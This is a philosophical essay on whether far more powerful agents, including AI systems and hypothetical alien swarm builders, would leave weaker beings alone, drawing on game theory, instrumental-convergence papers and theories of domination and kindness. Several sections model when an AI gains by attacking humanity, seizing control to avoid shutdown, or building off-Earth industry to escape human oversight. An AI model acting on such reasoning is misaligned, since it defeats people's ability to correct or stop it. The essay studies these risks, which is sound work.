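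AI systems could be given a narrow right to be left alone, under which nobody may delete them or change their goals, but their owners can still make them work. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, this right keeps people safe only while they exploit the AI rather than leave it alone. An AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500, and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting. If people stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by attacking them, because it would then get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

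The remedy is also fragile. It fails if attacking a peaceful opponent yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, because keeping the peace requires more than 1,000 for the AI and more than 3,000 for people, and 3,999 is not enough for both. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will respect its rights for long, since people lose whatever it gains from those rights.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. They use a sale to show the value of contracts. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one of them cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Without courts, both cheat. If courts make a cheat pay compensation, so that cheating yields only 2, both keep the bargain.

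No court could enforce a contract in which people and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a new medicine. Each deal would make both sides a little richer, and an attack would end all future deals. If an AI owned property, fines could also deter it.

The amount of future trade needed to keep the peace depends on how patient the two sides are. Suppose trade would bring each side 150 units in every period, starting now, on top of the 3,000 for mutual peace. With a discount factor of 0.95, the trade is worth 3,000, so peace is worth 6,000 in total, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. With a factor of 0.9, the trade is worth only 1,500, so peace is worth 4,500 and attacking is still better. Even patient sides need some trust that the other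 won't attack, because fighting back is still the best response to an attack.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AI, because a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. But they think comparative advantage could keep people useful long after AI had overtaken them. They mention cleaner fish, which can safely enter the mouths of larger predators to eat debris off their teeth. The predator gets a service it cannot easily perform for itself, and eating the fish would gain it only a small meal. An AI might gain far more by getting rid of people, because they take up land and sunlight.

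### Deals without a balance of power

A court can make a buyer pay because the court, backed by the police, is stronger than the buyer. If one party is stronger than the courts, it will keep a contract only as long as it wants to.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that people could rely on deals with a much more capable AI. They argue that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. An AI intent on its own survival might make a mutually beneficial deal while too weak to take over, but would probably drop it once it was strong enough. They compare this to peace between two nuclear powers, which may not last if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty.

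The argument is convincing about deals that depend on fear, but Thompson's ruler fears nobody and still has a reason to spare its subjects. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's game can have such a reason too, even if it becomes certain to win and attacking yields 5,000 whatever people do. If trade still brings it 150 units a period and its discount factor is 0.95, peace is worth 6,000 and it will not attack. But if better machines reduce its gain from trading with people to less than 100 a period, peace is worth less than 5,000 and it will attack. People might survive that change if they could still threaten serious harm, but not if they were only useful.

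Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator, because developers design AI systems to do things that people have traditionally done. A predator needs its prey, so hunting it to extinction would harm the predator too, whereas an invasive species competes with native species for the same place in the ecosystem and may drive them out.

The predator resembles Thompson's ruler, which lives off its subjects, although real predators don't plan ahead as the ruler does. Wolves don't spare deer so that there will be more next year, but they become rarer when deer do, which gives the deer a chance to recover. The invasive species resembles the ruler that has found a replacement for its subjects. Neither comparison fits every powerful agent. A civilisation from another star might want the sunlight even if it had no use for human work and no wish to take it over.

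### Trade and dependence

A weaker being can trade with a powerful agent and still count as left alone if it is free to refuse. Sylvania is free in this sense, because if it stops trading with Freedonia, it goes back to working 50 hours instead of 45, which is only a nuisance. It keeps this freedom only as long as it has its own fields and bakers, and after a few generations of importing buns it might have no bakers left.

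Even a self-sufficient Sylvania would not be free to refuse trade if its hot dogs were Freedonia's only reason not to take its fields. Similarly, an ally valued only for its help against a rival loses its protection once the rival is gone.

While the weaker being is still useful, the powerful agent also has reasons to interfere with it. It may want to direct the weaker being's work, keep it from trading with rivals, or stop it from switching to something it prefers. So an alliance can keep a weaker being alive, but it usually makes that being dependent on the powerful agent rather than leaving it alone.

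The exception is a benefit that interference would spoil. A biologist studying how a forest recovers from a fire without human help has to stay out of the forest. Builders who wanted to see how a civilisation develops by itself would likewise have to keep away from its planet, at least until they had learned what they wanted to know.

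## Whether control is compatible with leaving alone

Builders who want to see how a civilisation develops by itself still have reason to make sure it never becomes dangerous to them. They might control the planet just enough to prevent that and otherwise leave it alone. But if power is useful for almost any aim, they might want full control of the planet whatever its inhabitants are like, and would then leave it alone only temporarily.

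### Whether agents generally want power over others

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited claim about the usefulness of power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, so an agent that gains new abilities without losing any old ones becomes more powerful. He then imagines an agent with random aims, meaning that every possible outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. Given a choice between two positions, this agent will probably choose the one that gives it more power. It is practically certain to do so if the extra power improves its prospects whatever its aims, as a large supply of energy might.

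Real choices rarely look like this, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first rules out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second raises the chance of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first power, which rules that outcome out, while the second would leave a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second power, which gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what agents with unknown aims will choose.

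Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts more about agents that could get nearly absolute power. Most of them would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by seeking it. But an agent can want power for itself without wanting others to have none. Tarsney's example is a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves to future research the question of when agents with very different aims have reason to disempower others.

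A powerful agent gains little power by controlling a being that already cannot stop it. The builders of a swarm, for example, would gain almost no new abilities by ruling a planet that cannot interfere with them. If they want control only as a means to other aims, they have the least reason to seek it when the difference in power is greatest, provided that difference lasts and they want nothing on the planet.

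Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical than Tarsney. He points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options she can have a bias, but this means only that she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing one particular option out of *n*. In one example, her chances of choosing each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

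Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss and two co-authors, 2025) disputes the second bias, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Two of these biases conflict when Sia considers plans for gaining power. There are more such plans, because power opens up later choices, but they leave more to chance. In an online discussion, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

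An agent like Sia, which prefers to leave less to chance, may prefer to stay away from its neighbours rather than control them. Although prisoners are easier to predict than free people, conquering a planet can have unpredictable consequences.

We can learn little from either result about an agent whose aims are partly known. Anyone who builds a swarm of solar collectors presumably wants a great deal of energy, and is more likely than Sia to want control of whatever supplies it. Tarsney and Gallow show only that having aims does not by itself give an agent a reason to control everyone within reach. The agent needs a more specific reason, and the most obvious one is fear of a future rival.

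### A single prohibition

The builders could deal with that fear by watching the planet and forbidding only the construction of anything that could rival them. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov similarly suggests that the first AI systems able to develop technology without human help might try to stop anyone from building more capable ones, because they could not be sure what those systems would want. He also thinks that AI systems with a large enough advantage over people could easily guard against any danger people posed.

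A prohibition of this kind can replace a promise the weaker side cannot make. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, with a discount factor of 0.9, attacking was worth 8.5 units to the stronger side and peace at most 6.4, because the weaker side would catch up. If the stronger side can prevent that, peace is worth up to 10 units, minus the effort of enforcement. Enforcement at 0.1 units a period takes away 1 unit in today's terms, leaving 9, so the stronger side does better by keeping the peace. It would attack only if enforcement took more than 0.15 units a period.

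This margin shrinks when the difference in power is very large. If the stronger side is certain to win and would lose only 0.01 units by fighting, attacking is worth 9.99 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prohibition is then better only if enforcing it takes less than 0.001 units a period. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.0001. An agent that can kill its neighbours with almost no effort will therefore let them live under guard only if guarding them also takes almost no effort, or if it places some value on their lives. With the discount factor of 0.9, an agent that valued the inhabitants' survival at just 0.01 units a period would accept eleven times as much enforcement effort as one that gave their survival no weight.

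### How the prohibition can widen

The builders would have to keep watching for as long as they feared a rival. Suppose that once a century someone on the planet secretly tries to build a rival, and the builders catch 99.9 per cent of attempts. Their chance of catching every attempt over 1,000 centuries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99.9 per cent, their chance in a single century, they could miss only about one attempt in a million.

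Stricter guarding also means stopping more harmless projects. If stopping a project takes the builders one unit of effort and a rival would cause them to lose a billion, they gain by stopping any project with more than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a rival. Nearly all the projects they stopped would be harmless. If they cared enough about these mistakes to count each one as a loss of a million units, they would stop a project only when the chance was above about one in a thousand.

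The builders would probably restrict research first. Faster computers can improve weather forecasts, but they might also help someone build a powerful AI, so the builders might restrict computing research for both purposes. A ban on research is hard to enforce if millions of people know how to do the work in secret, so the builders could then restrict who learns the relevant mathematics. People also teach one another outside schools, so enforcing that restriction might require reading their messages and deleting some. The builders could take each of these steps without ill will, to make the original prohibition harder to evade.

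In 1979 the United States government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had not used secret documents, but the government argued that the law made such information secret even if someone worked it out independently. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information. A restriction on weapons had also restricted communication, but the magazine could fight it in court and other people could publish anyway. The planet's inhabitants might have no court and no means of publishing anything the builders wanted to suppress.

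The prohibition is easier to keep narrow if a rival would need something conspicuous, such as a power station the size of a small country. The builders could watch for that from orbit and ignore what people learned or said. If they could easily defeat a rival long after its construction, they could also wait for clear evidence. The arrangement is therefore less intrusive when the builders have a lasting, overwhelming advantage, and is likely to be most intrusive when they are only slightly ahead or think a single discovery could end their advantage.

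### The kindly master

Only the builders decide whether the prohibition stays narrow. The philosopher Philip Pettit has based a theory of freedom on objections to this kind of dependence. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces the idea and its illustration, the kindly slave master, to the Romans, who thought that having a master in itself made a person unfree.

Isaiah Berlin thought of options as doors, and held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) accepts this but adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people can go through them only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and he equates freedom with non-domination,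 the absence of anyone who has such control.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) lists ways of interfering with a choice. One can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, or mislead someone about it. Builders remove an option if they dismantle every rival AI, and attach a penalty if they threaten to punish anyone who makes one. They could also fake experimental results so that the inhabitants think a rival is impossible, which would leave them with false beliefs about much more than AI. All three methods interfere with the inhabitants, so a planet under even one prohibition is not strictly left alone.

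Pettit also argues that people can be unfree without knowing it. If someone had the power to interfere with their important choices last year, they were unfree then, even if nothing happened and they only found out later. But whoever has the power must know that they have it. The builders would therefore dominate a planet whose inhabitants had never heard of them, but only once the builders realised that they could interfere.

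Pettit asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which does not require complete protection from others. Laws, social norms, or the prospect of disgrace can make this possible. If the builders had many separate governments, laws among them might protect the planet from any single government, but not from all the builders acting together.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people have more reason to object to subordination, which means ranking below someone else, than to domination. Pettit reads Kolodny as saying that the stronger person may be able to end subordination by refusing to use or endorse the power behind it. That refusal would not end domination, because the power would still be there. Builders who sincerely regarded the inhabitants as equals and never interfered with them would still dominate them.

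### Friendly superintelligence

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even such luck would be a disaster for human freedom. Many writers on AI risk want to ensure that a superintelligence would care about people, but they also assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even if it did care, people would be safe only as long as it wanted them to be.

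Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. A friendly superintelligence might interfere only when this was good for people, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. The superintelligence might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when its reasons don't convince them and overthrow it as a last resort, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

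Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if a superintelligence's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would be safe only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. Fixed aims would also be dangerous if the makers had misunderstood what people need. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should question whether to do AI research at all.

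The argument is convincing if freedom means non-domination, but it applies to any superintelligence that people cannot hold in check, however it behaves. We therefore can't use it to judge how likely the superintelligence is to interfere. It also doesn't show that domination by a restrained agent would be worse than every alternative, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. If the alternative were extinction, most people would probably agree.

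### The value of choices nobody touches

On a rival view, which Moen associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them from doing it. On this view, the inhabitants of a planet that the builders never touch are free to do whatever they are able to do. A supporter of this view can still worry that the builders might use their power one day, but the worry should depend on how likely that is.

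Suppose two planets each have a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in the next million years. An asteroid threatens one, and the other has powerful neighbours who leave it alone but might change their minds. Someone who cared only about what happens to the inhabitants would consider the two equally badly off. For Pettit, only the second planet is dominated, because an asteroid has no will that anyone could be subject to. He could add that domination changes how people live. Sparrow points out that people who know they depend on a superior have reason to please it and find it harder to make plans. If the inhabitants don't know about their neighbours, though, that harm disappears, and it is harder to say how they are worse off than the people threatened by the asteroid.

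Boccacci (2023) takes a position between these two views in *Domination and Freedom*, arguing that domination lowers the value of people's freedom but not its amount. On that account, the inhabitants of the second planet have as much freedom as they would without neighbours, but it is worth less.

Nesov's post supports the view that people could keep most of what matters under a much more powerful agent. Nesov argues that a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims. It would then shape the world so that weaker minds kept making their own decisions and living with the consequences, even if their values differed from its own. He compares this to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without coercing them.

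The comparison with physics leaves out the difference that matters most to Pettit, which is that a superintelligence might be able to decide to coerce someone and physics cannot. A superintelligence would resemble physics only if its aim of non-coercion could never change, and that is the case Sparrow found hard to classify. How long a guardian keeps its aims therefore matters to both sides, though for different reasons.

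Nesov expects that AI systems with a slight concern for human welfare would let people live very well on a tiny share of the available resources, but would keep the rest. He estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. Without a considerable share of them, people could never grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AI systems, and their civilisation would run out of energy sooner. The builders of a swarm could limit the future of an inhabited planet in the same way by claiming everything around it first, even if they left its inhabitants enough to live on and never interfered in what they were doing.

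### Moving away

Distance might help solve these problems, because an agent has less reason to interfere with beings who are far away. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) suggests that an AI system that people can still switch off could cooperate with them while building its own industry away from the Earth. Much of the debate assumes that such a system could make itself safe only by taking control of the Earth. Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful minerals. The system would need complex parts from the Earth at first, but fewer as its factories improved. Potapov thinks this process might take between several decades and a century.

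Potapov uses Saklakov's model of an AI system that may seize control to avoid shutdown, but does not calculate how much the extra option would matter. The earlier example gives some idea. A patient system with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period gained by confronting people if it would lose less than about 49 units by doing so. If cooperating for 20 periods would let it move out of their reach for good, cooperation would be worth about 84 units instead of 50, and confrontation would be better only if the system lost less than about 15. Potapov expects the loss from early confrontation to be larger than it otherwise would be, because confrontation could cut the system off from factories it still needed.

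On his account, moving away can remove three motives for conflict: the fear of shutdown, competition for the Earth's resources, and the wish to escape human oversight. Moving away does not make the system benevolent or determine how it would treat people once it no longer depended on them. The commitment problem also remains, because people might stop cooperating if they became afraid, and the system could not easily prove that it would never attack them. An AI system building an independent industry would closely resemble the growing neighbour that a stronger side has reason to attack early.

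Potapov may also overestimate how much distance would reduce the system's interest in the Earth. A system that no longer needs the Earth's resources may still have a use for them, and one that can build an industry on Mars can probably come back. It might also want to stay close for fear of a rival, since even a single prohibition becomes harder to enforce from farther away. It would see events on the Earth between 3 and 22 minutes late from Mars, but more than four years late from Proxima Centauri, which might be too late to stop a dangerous project.

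Moving away would free the AI system from domination by people, who could no longer switch it off, but the system would still dominate people if it later became powerful enough to return and override them.

### Restraint without equality

The builders of a swarm could stop dominating the planet in two ways. They could move so far away that they could never return, for example to a galaxy that the expansion of the universe would soon carry out of reach. Or they could give the inhabitants a way to stop them, such as a switch that would shut down the whole swarm. The inhabitants would then no longer be weaker beings in the strict sense, and the builders would have a new reason to fear them.

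Non-interference requires only that the builders hold back, and a large difference in power does not make that impossible. If they also enforce a prohibition, they leave the inhabitants alone only in the choices it does not affect. Those choices could still include nearly everything the inhabitants care about, if the builders are confident enough of their lead to ignore what the inhabitants study and say to one another.

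## Reasons to leave others alone for their own sake

The swarm's builders might also hold back because they care about the inhabitants, or because they think the inhabitants have a right to be left alone. The philosopher David Hume thought that only compassion could restrain an agent that powerful. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone regret provoking them. He says people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" but not justice, and that the creatures could own nothing.

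Hume argues that justice binds people only where its rules are useful. Property rules are useful because most goods are scarce, but not desperately so, and because people are partly selfish. If everyone always had more than enough, nobody would bother to call anything "mine". After a shipwreck, nobody would blame a survivor for grabbing whatever would keep him afloat. On Hume's view, the strong have no use for such rules towards creatures who can never retaliate, so justice does not bind the strong in how they treat them.

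Hume's "gentle usage" protects weaker beings much less than leaving them alone would. His creatures must give up whatever people want, so builders who followed him could take the planet as long as they first moved the inhabitants somewhere comfortable. The stronger side also decides who is too weak to be owed justice. Hume thought animals really were too weak, but he wrote that Europeans had only been "tempted" to imagine the same of Native Americans, and had then treated them without justice or even humanity.

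### Agreements that leave out the powerless

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to show that even self-interested people have reason to be moral, and it runs into Hume's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier's moral rules are the terms on which such people would agree to cooperate. They benefit from keeping to the terms because others will cooperate only with people they can trust. In his theory, the fair bargain minimizes the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what they could have hoped for.

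Suppose the builders could produce 100 units alone, the inhabitants 10 alone, and the two together 130. Cooperation adds 20 units. The most either side could hope for is all 20, and any unequal split would make one side give up more than half of that, so each gets 10. If the two together could produce only 110, cooperation would add nothing, and the builders would have no reason to accept any rules.

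Gauthier adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with gains they made by leaving others worse off. His reason is that people won't keep a bargain that began with robbery. Builders who don't want a bargain can therefore ignore the condition, so it doesn't protect the inhabitants from them.

Eggers points out in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism* that Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, so small children and comatose patients are not excluded merely because they cannot consent. The same is true of the inhabitants, who would be excluded only if they had nothing to contribute and no way to disrupt what others do.

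Andrew Cohen has suggested a way to include such beings. In the encyclopedia's illustration, Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog. Similarly, one faction of the builders could refuse to maintain its part of the swarm unless the others spared the planet, which would give the others a selfish reason to spare it. The inhabitants would be safe as long as the faction cared about them and the other builders needed the faction. This solution therefore still depends on somebody powerful caring about the weak for a reason other than self-interest.

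### Two replies to Hume

Theories in the tradition of Immanuel Kant base morality on respect instead of advantage. Under these theories, people must be able to justify a moral rule to each person it affects, however little that person has to offer. Kant himself did not extend this respect to animals. He thought people who treated animals cruelly wronged only other people or themselves.

Christine Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, describes her book *Fellow Creatures* as a Kantian account of what people owe to other animals. She argues that people treat what is good for them as worth pursuing because it matters to them, and that people can understand that other animals' lives matter to those animals in the same way. Her argument does not depend on whether an animal can harm people. In a passage quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures*, a review of the book,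 she concludes that "every animal must be regarded as an end in herself".

An agent might escape Korsgaard's argument by never claiming that its aims are worth anything. If the builders collect energy without supposing that this is good in any sense others should recognise, they do not contradict themselves by ignoring the inhabitants. A Kantian can answer that acting for reasons requires treating some aims as worth pursuing. That may be true of people, but it is much less clear that it is true of every agent able to build a swarm.

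In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Martha Nussbaum rejects Hume's account of the conditions under which justice makes sense, and regrets that John Rawls, the best-known modern theorist of the social contract, adopted it. She thinks people also want justice for its own sake, and cites the growing inclusion of disabled people as evidence. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, she groups disability, justice between nations and justice for animals together as problems involving large differences in power. Her "capabilities approach" is based on what each being must be able to do to live with dignity, regardless of what it can offer in return.

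The inclusion of disabled people shows that a majority can accept burdens for people who could never have forced it to. But disabled people have relatives and friends in that majority, many of them can vote, and anyone may become disabled. The inhabitants of a planet inside a swarm have no such connections to the builders.

### Slight kindness

Even if Korsgaard or Nussbaum is right about what the strong owe the weak, a powerful agent may not act on that obligation. Paul Christiano has argued that very little goodwill would be enough for it to leave weaker beings alone. He asks whether an AI would care, even slightly, about whatever weaker beings exist, and he measures this kindness by the share of its resources the AI would use to help them get what they want.

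Christiano estimates that humanity devotes well over a millionth of its resources to kindness toward weaker beings, which is plausible. A millionth of the world's yearly economic output is about $110 million, and the RSPCA, a single British animal charity, usually spends more than that in a year. Yet people also kill billions of farm animals. Christiano accepts that people kill cows to get something else they want, so kindness on this scale protects only beings that people have little to gain by harming.

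His main argument is that a mind with many separate preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose a mind has a trillion equally strong preferences, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one preference is kind is about 63 per cent. If each chance is one in ten trillion, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. But if all the preferences come from one source, so that either all are kind or none is, the probability is the same as for a single preference.

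Christiano adds that evolution and training would do little to remove such slight kindness, because it hardly interferes with anything else the agent wants. Humanity is only one example of a clever species with some kindness, but he trusts that example more than any guess about minds in general. Developers also train AI systems to behave kindly and to imitate people.

Nate Soares thinks people became kind through a long series of accidents that an AI would probably not share. Kindness helped people's ancestors win allies and so raise more children, but a reputation for honesty or an easily read mind might have worked just as well. People may feel empathy because they imagine another person's pain with the same parts of the mind that register their own, and an AI might not. An AI could also lose its kindness by reflecting on it. If it noticed that it cared about a smiling person in front of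 its camera but not about people far away, it might resolve the inconsistency by caring about neither.

Christiano thinks a long list of accidents makes his case stronger, because other minds would have accidents of their own, some of which would also lead to kindness. He is more impressed by the objection that evolution shaped people's feelings while people were still not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He agrees that if kindness were a real handicap during that training, enough training would make the AI stop being kind.

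Neither of them can measure how common kindness is among possible minds. Christiano's argument makes it hard to be confident that an AI would have none, but he has still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because war or rapid industrial growth could kill them even if the AI cared a little.

### What a trillionth would buy

Whether slight kindness would save the Earth depends on how much else the agent has. The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, so an agent that held only the Sun and gave only a trillionth of its output to weaker beings would not spare the Earth's sunlight. If the agent held about 450 similar stars, a trillionth of their output would be enough. If it held a hundred billion, roughly a galaxy's worth, a trillionth would cover the Earth's sunlight more than 200 million times over.

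An agent that has just built its first swarm does not have 450 stars yet, so its patience matters. Suppose it will hold only the Sun for 200,000 years and then get all hundred billion stars at once. With a discount factor of 0.9999 a year, everything it will ever have is worth about 207 times as much today as the Sun's output alone, and a trillionth of that is less than half of what the Earth's light is worth. With a factor of 0.99995, the multiple rises to 4.5 million, and a trillionth of the total is far more than the Earth's light is worth.

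Delay may be a bigger obstacle than sunlight. In the earlier example of an agent that loses a galaxy every three years, a month's delay lost about 3 parts in a trillion of everything within its reach. An agent willing to give up a trillionth would therefore accept a delay of only about eleven days. If sparing the Earth lost a billionth, the top of Christiano's range, the agent would need to be a thousand times as kind. An impatient agent would need to be kinder still. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, being willing to give up even a millionth would be far too little to justify a month's delay.

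An agent with too little kindness to delay its plans for people's sake might still keep them alive. Christiano mentions that it could make them live somewhere unpleasant for a while, or freeze them and revive them later. Either would require much less of the agent than leaving the Earth habitable. But an agent that removed everyone from the planet, stripped it and revived them afterwards would not have left them alone. Keeping people alive may therefore take much less kindness than not interfering with them.

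### Kindness that replaces its objects

Soares also thinks that an agent kind enough to give up the resources needed to spare the Earth might use them for something it liked better. He says he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship rather than grant its wishes.

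The same reasoning can lead the builders to replace the inhabitants. Suppose the builders like having living things nearby, and the present inhabitants give them 1 unit of satisfaction. Redesigned inhabitants, more peaceful and better looking, would give them 3 and use no more light. Builders who simply like that kind of being will prefer the new ones. People's fondness for dogs has had a somewhat similar effect. It has kept many dogs fed and sheltered, but it also led breeders to produce pugs, many of which struggle to breathe.

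Christiano's definition of kindness rules out replacing existing beings, because it means caring about what those beings want. Soares doubts that people are kind in that sense, even one part in a million. He also thinks there are too many ways to decide what a being wants. For example, an agent might grant people's spoken wishes, which only the most careful people would survive. It is also hard to say whether satisfying a baby's wants includes letting the baby grow up.

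### Valuing a pattern and respecting a boundary

To keep the existing inhabitants as they are, an agent needs a reason other than liking beings of their kind, and Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* suggests what that reason might be. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith notes that a utilitarian with enough power would have much the same effect, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

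Clippy and the utilitarian both value a *pattern*, meaning that they want the world to contain as much as possible of one thing. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet enjoy 1 unit of happiness, and machines made from the planet could enjoy 1,000. If an agent values only the total, its concern for happiness will lead it to replace the inhabitants. Very few existing beings are the best possible use of their matter, whatever pattern the agent prefers.

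An agent that respects *boundaries* leaves some things for others to decide, even if it would decide them differently. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people whose great passion is making paperclips, which they pile up in their own garages and gardens. Neighbours may think this wastes metal, but in a liberal society it is none of their business. He calls a wish to control what others do with their own things a "meddling" preference. He thinks someone who woke up among peaceful aliens and could easily take over should mostly leave them alone, even if the aliens did nothing but make paperclips.

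Only respect for boundaries clearly supports non-interference. An agent that values a pattern has to reconsider whether a planet could hold something better each time its technology improves. An agent that respects boundaries does not make that comparison, so a better use for the planet would not be a reason to take it.

Somebody still has to decide where the boundaries are. The planet's soil and air presumably belong to its inhabitants, but it is less obvious that sunlight belongs to them before it reaches the planet. If it doesn't, the builders could block all of it without crossing a boundary. Carlsmith admits that such questions are hard, and asks without answering whether wild animals have rights to their territory. He also says that distant galaxies do not already belong to humanity in any meaningful sense, so the builders could respect his boundaries and still take everything outside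 the planet's own system. He does not claim that many kinds of agent would arrive at this ethic.

Concern for boundaries can even become a reason to invade. Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop a genocide, or enter a home to stop child abuse. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished respecting rights oneself from trying to minimise the total number of violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Builders who wanted as few violations as possible would have to police the planet's murders, while those who only refused to violate anyone's rights themselves would stay away.

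### When care means stepping in

People are already in the builders' position towards wild animals. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a year. If the number of cod stays the same, only about two of a pair's offspring live to breed, and nearly all the rest die young, many of them eaten or starved. Nobody knows how many can feel anything by the time they die. But mice and songbirds also lose most of their young, and they very probably can feel.

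Some philosophers conclude that people should look for ways to reduce the suffering of wild animals. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argues that a painful death is just as bad for a gazelle when a tiger causes it as when a person does. On that view, the fact that a harm is natural does not excuse someone who could easily prevent it.

Preventing predation is rarely easy, though. To protect gazelles from tigers, people would have to feed the tigers something else and then keep the gazelles from multiplying to the point of starvation. Philosophy Now's *Fellow Creatures by Christine Korsgaard* reports her view that people would be obliged to end predation only if they took on the role of the animals' creator, which they have no duty to do. Her view limits what care requires, but it is less convincing for an agent that has already rearranged a star system and could easily take on that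 role.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend non-intervention by arguing that wild animals form sovereign communities with a right to run their own lives on their own territory. Wild animals know how to find food, avoid danger and raise young without human help, and people who took over these tasks would resemble colonial rulers. Donaldson and Kymlicka do not treat predation as a sign that a community has failed. They allow outsiders to help as long as the community can carry on by itself afterwards.

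Their theory also suggests an answer to the question about sunlight. If sovereignty protects whatever a community needs to keep living in its own way, the builders must not take the planet's light or heat its oceans, even if they never land on it. This is very close to the definition of leaving alone given at the start, but it is based on the community's right rather than the builders' convenience.

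The philosopher Oscar Horta objected to Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument in 2013, pointing out that most wild animals die soon after birth. If nearly every child in a human country starved or died violently, few people would defend staying out on the grounds that the country governed itself. Among wild animals, the argument is strongest for those such as elephants, which raise a few young with great care, and weakest for those such as cod, whose young nearly all die early. It is stronger still for a planet of people, who can say whether they think their society is working.

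Small interventions can help, but they usually have wider effects. From 1978, several European governments put out bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes, and the disease disappeared from foxes across most of western Europe. The governments did this mainly to protect people and their animals, but it also spared many foxes a horrible death. Fox numbers then rose in many places, which was worse for the animals that foxes eat.

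### Helping beings who cannot understand

Stepping in is even harder when the weaker beings cannot understand the help being offered. Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through imaginary memoirs of humans whose purpose is to serve ants. He asks how people could direct a superintelligence, not whether strong agents have a duty to help. But each memoir sets a different limit on what the helpers may do, and together they show how much depends on that limit.

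In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many ants. In the next, the humans may also act, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

In a later memoir, the humans are allowed to do anything except change the ants' way of life. They fight new diseases, start to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. The ants survive in unaltered ant hills and never learn that other planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether the ants would have liked to live on some of those planets, even in slightly different hills.

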